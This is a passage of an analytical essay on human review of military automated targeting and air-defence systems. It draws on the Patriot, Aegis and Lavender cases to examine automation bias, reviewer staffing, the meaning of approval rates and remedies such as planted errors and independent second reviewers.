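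None of these experiments tested an officer at the end of a night shift, or one who would have to refuse a general's preferred target. Their percentages are not directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Still, people deferred to the advice much more often when they had nothing to check it against, which supports giving reviewers their own source to check it against.

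Reliable software can make review harder. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a literature review that found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A supplier that halves the error rate may therefore also reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains how the US Army and Navy use similar automation differently. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can fire without a human order. Before the Iraq war, Army guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy involves several qualified sailors in identifying a contact, and its training stresses that the equipment can fail.

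The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to decide. The UK Ministry of Defence inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew also had little independent information. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that the aircraft's identification transponder had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was operating autonomously because of its communications suite.

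*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The human decision complied with the rules but did not work as a check.

After the Tornado was shot down, Patriot units added a safeguard, which Hawley, who led the Army's later work on the shootdowns, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, which gave commanders a "second look" before anything could fire. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F-18. The director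 either did not know that the order would let the system fire or forgot it under pressure. A second look therefore needs a display of what the system will do next and a separate command to fire.

Real missiles were also rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body: nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. Yet Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly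 fire problems* (2003).

The Navy's approach did not prevent the opposite mistake. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, which was also fighting Iranian vessels, reported it as military and descending. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also quote a 1991 Navy training manual, which warned that identification equipment might malfunction but still set a dangerous default if time was short and no correct reply came: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

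*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that how militaries buy and develop software was central to such accidents. It describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the system tracked missiles less precisely after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. No one reviewing tracks at the console could have corrected the fault. Reviewers' reports of odd behaviour need to reach the people who maintain the software, and crews need to hear about known faults.

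### Lavender

The reports of 20-second reviews of Lavender's recommendations in Gaza come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army approved its wide use after a sample check found it right about 90 per cent of the time. Some said they used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

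If those accounts are accurate, the review confirmed only that a target was male. It could catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone. At 90 per cent accuracy, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong, and most of the men marked by mistake would pass the review.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin judge that the early claim that reviews lasted only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted.

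These versions point to different failures. If officers skipped the checks, the military needed better review. If commanders knowingly accepted weak evidence, even a careful reviewer could have applied their standard and approved the same people. A rule requiring analysts to verify each target does not show how they did so. Logs showing what each analyst opened, how long they spent on it and how often they refused a target could help settle the dispute, but the public has not seen any.

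### How many reviewers a headquarters needs

Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day at 30 minutes each takes 500 person-hours, or about 21 people working around the clock. At 20 seconds each, it takes under six person-hours, so one officer could finish within a shift. A shortage of reviewers can therefore lead to shorter reviews even if no one orders them.

Keeping 21 posts staffed around the clock takes about 63 people on eight-hour shifts, before allowing for leave or sickness. That is three times the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' Maven cell. The same 21 posts could have reviewed all 37,000 of Lavender's reported names in 37 days.

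This assumes that targets arrive evenly. Twenty-one reviewers can finish 42 targets an hour. If 200 of the day's 1,000 targets arrive in one hour and the rest are spread over the other 23, the backlog from the busy hour will take about 22 hours to clear. The headquarters needs spare reviewers, or an order about which targets will wait.

Fixed targets are easier to handle because staff can review them before the fighting. Spread over 25 days, the 500 hours of review come to 20 hours a day, which three people could cover. A second check on the day of the strikes is essential because a building's use may have changed since the review. At five minutes per target, this check would add about 83 hours of work, which would take 11 people on eight-hour shifts.

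### Why a high approval rate proves little

These three invented headquarters each review 1,000 judgements and approve 99 per cent of them:

| | Wrong judgements received | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, careless reviewer | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Good system, reviewer rejects the wrong cases | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

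The approval rate does not show which of these rows applies to a headquarters. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may be poor or the staff may distrust a good system.

To check whether reviewers catch errors, someone has to find out which judgements were right. People outside the reviewing team can investigate random samples of approvals and rejections to estimate the share of wrong judgements that reviewers stop, called *d* in the review rule, and the share of correct ones that they reject. Review times can be a useful warning, but they don't measure quality, since an experienced analyst may recognise a school in ten seconds while a novice spends ten minutes looking at it.

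### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record a human estimate first | Mixed: many people still switch | Takes time, and the first estimate may be poor |
| Plant known errors | Measures the catch rate directly, but its effect on vigilance in a headquarters is uncertain | Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases |
| Add a second reviewer | Depends on how separately the two work | Doubles the staff |
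| Rotate reviewers | Long monitoring is known to be difficult, but the experiments above did not test rotation | Frequent changes of job prevent expertise |
| Train reviewers | Cadets did better, but the cause is unproven | Drills may teach quick approval |
| Track rejections with reasons | Shows where people and software disagree | Misses the errors that everyone approved |

Writing down an estimate before seeing the software's answer makes people look at the evidence themselves. Holbrook and colleagues recommend giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think reduced overtrust. But the participants in all four experiments above gave a first answer before they saw advice, and many still abandoned that answer. The first estimate is most useful as a record, because it shows when the software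 changed someone's mind. A headquarters could require anyone who switches to name the evidence that justified the change.

Planted errors work like the fictional weapons that airport security software inserts into X-ray images of real bags. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Combining results from several months or reviewers gives a more precise estimate. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a clinic with an old military record, and a few should be omissions, such as a launcher that the software did not mark. In live work, the software must withdraw each planted case before anyone can act on it, and cases involving possible strikes are safer to plant in an exercise.

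A second reviewer helps most when working independently of the first. If each independently catches 60 per cent of errors, together they catch 84 per cent. If the second sees the first's approval and catches only a fifth of the errors the first missed, together they catch 68 per cent. The second reviewer should therefore start without knowing the first decision and, where possible, use a different source. Having two reviewers for each of the 1,000 targets would require 42 posts around the clock, so many headquarters would have to reserve second reviews for the most serious cases.

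Rotating tasks during a shift may help with boredom. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's air defence chief, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But rotating people into new jobs every few months harms skill. Hawley found that Patriot crews did not stay in hands-on roles long enough to become truly proficient.

Training has to include cases in which the software is wrong. Before 2003, Patriot training rewarded "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army later added incidents like the shootdowns to the training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not make the training much longer. As of 2017, similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

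Reasons for rejecting a judgement are most useful when they name the evidence. An entry for an invented target could look like this:

```
TARGET 417: farm building beside north road

BEFORE SEEING THE SOFTWARE'S ANSWER
  Reviewer's estimate   Hay store, 70% sure
  Sources opened        Drone video, patrol report

AFTER
  Software's answer     Launcher shelter, 84%
  Decision              Not confirmed
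  Reason                No heavy vehicle tracks at the door
  Needed next           Heat image by 16:00
  Time spent            22 minutes
```

If ten reviewers mention missing vehicle tracks in one week, the developers have a fault to investigate. If one reviewer rejects ten times as many shelters as the others, a supervisor can check whether that person is unusually careful or distrusts the software. Nobody should set a target for rejections, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good judgements.

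### When review adds errors and delay

A human check can make the overall result less accurate. Suppose software is right about 950 of 1,000 proposed targets, and reviewers stop 30 of the 50 wrong ones but also reject 48 of the correct ones. The headquarters now makes the right decision in 932 cases, down from 950, but review has reduced the number of wrong strikes from 50 to 20. Sparing 30 wrong targets is worth delaying 48 attacks when the strikes are planned, but rejecting 48 correct warnings of incoming missiles could be disastrous.

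The Air Force faced the second problem in 2003. After the F-18 loss, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done. Hawley supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, provided that crews know when to trust the system.

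Reviewers of planned strikes usually have time for a third answer besides approve and reject. They can answer "not confirmed", name the missing piece of evidence and set a deadline, which turns many mistaken rejections into delays of an hour or two. This also gives an unsure reviewer an alternative to deferring to the software. It is less useful against a launcher that may drive away in 30 minutes. Staff could also overuse it to avoid difficult decisions, so someone has to track how often the extra evidence changes the result.

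An exercise can measure whether human review helps with a particular task. Staff would give the same cases to the software alone, to people alone and to people reviewing the software's output. Judges who know the correct answers would count wrong approvals and wrong rejections and record the time taken. The commander can drop review of routine supply forecasts if it makes them worse. The legal duty to verify targets remains, however, so if review makes strike decisions worse, the commander has to improve the review or reduce the number of strikes.
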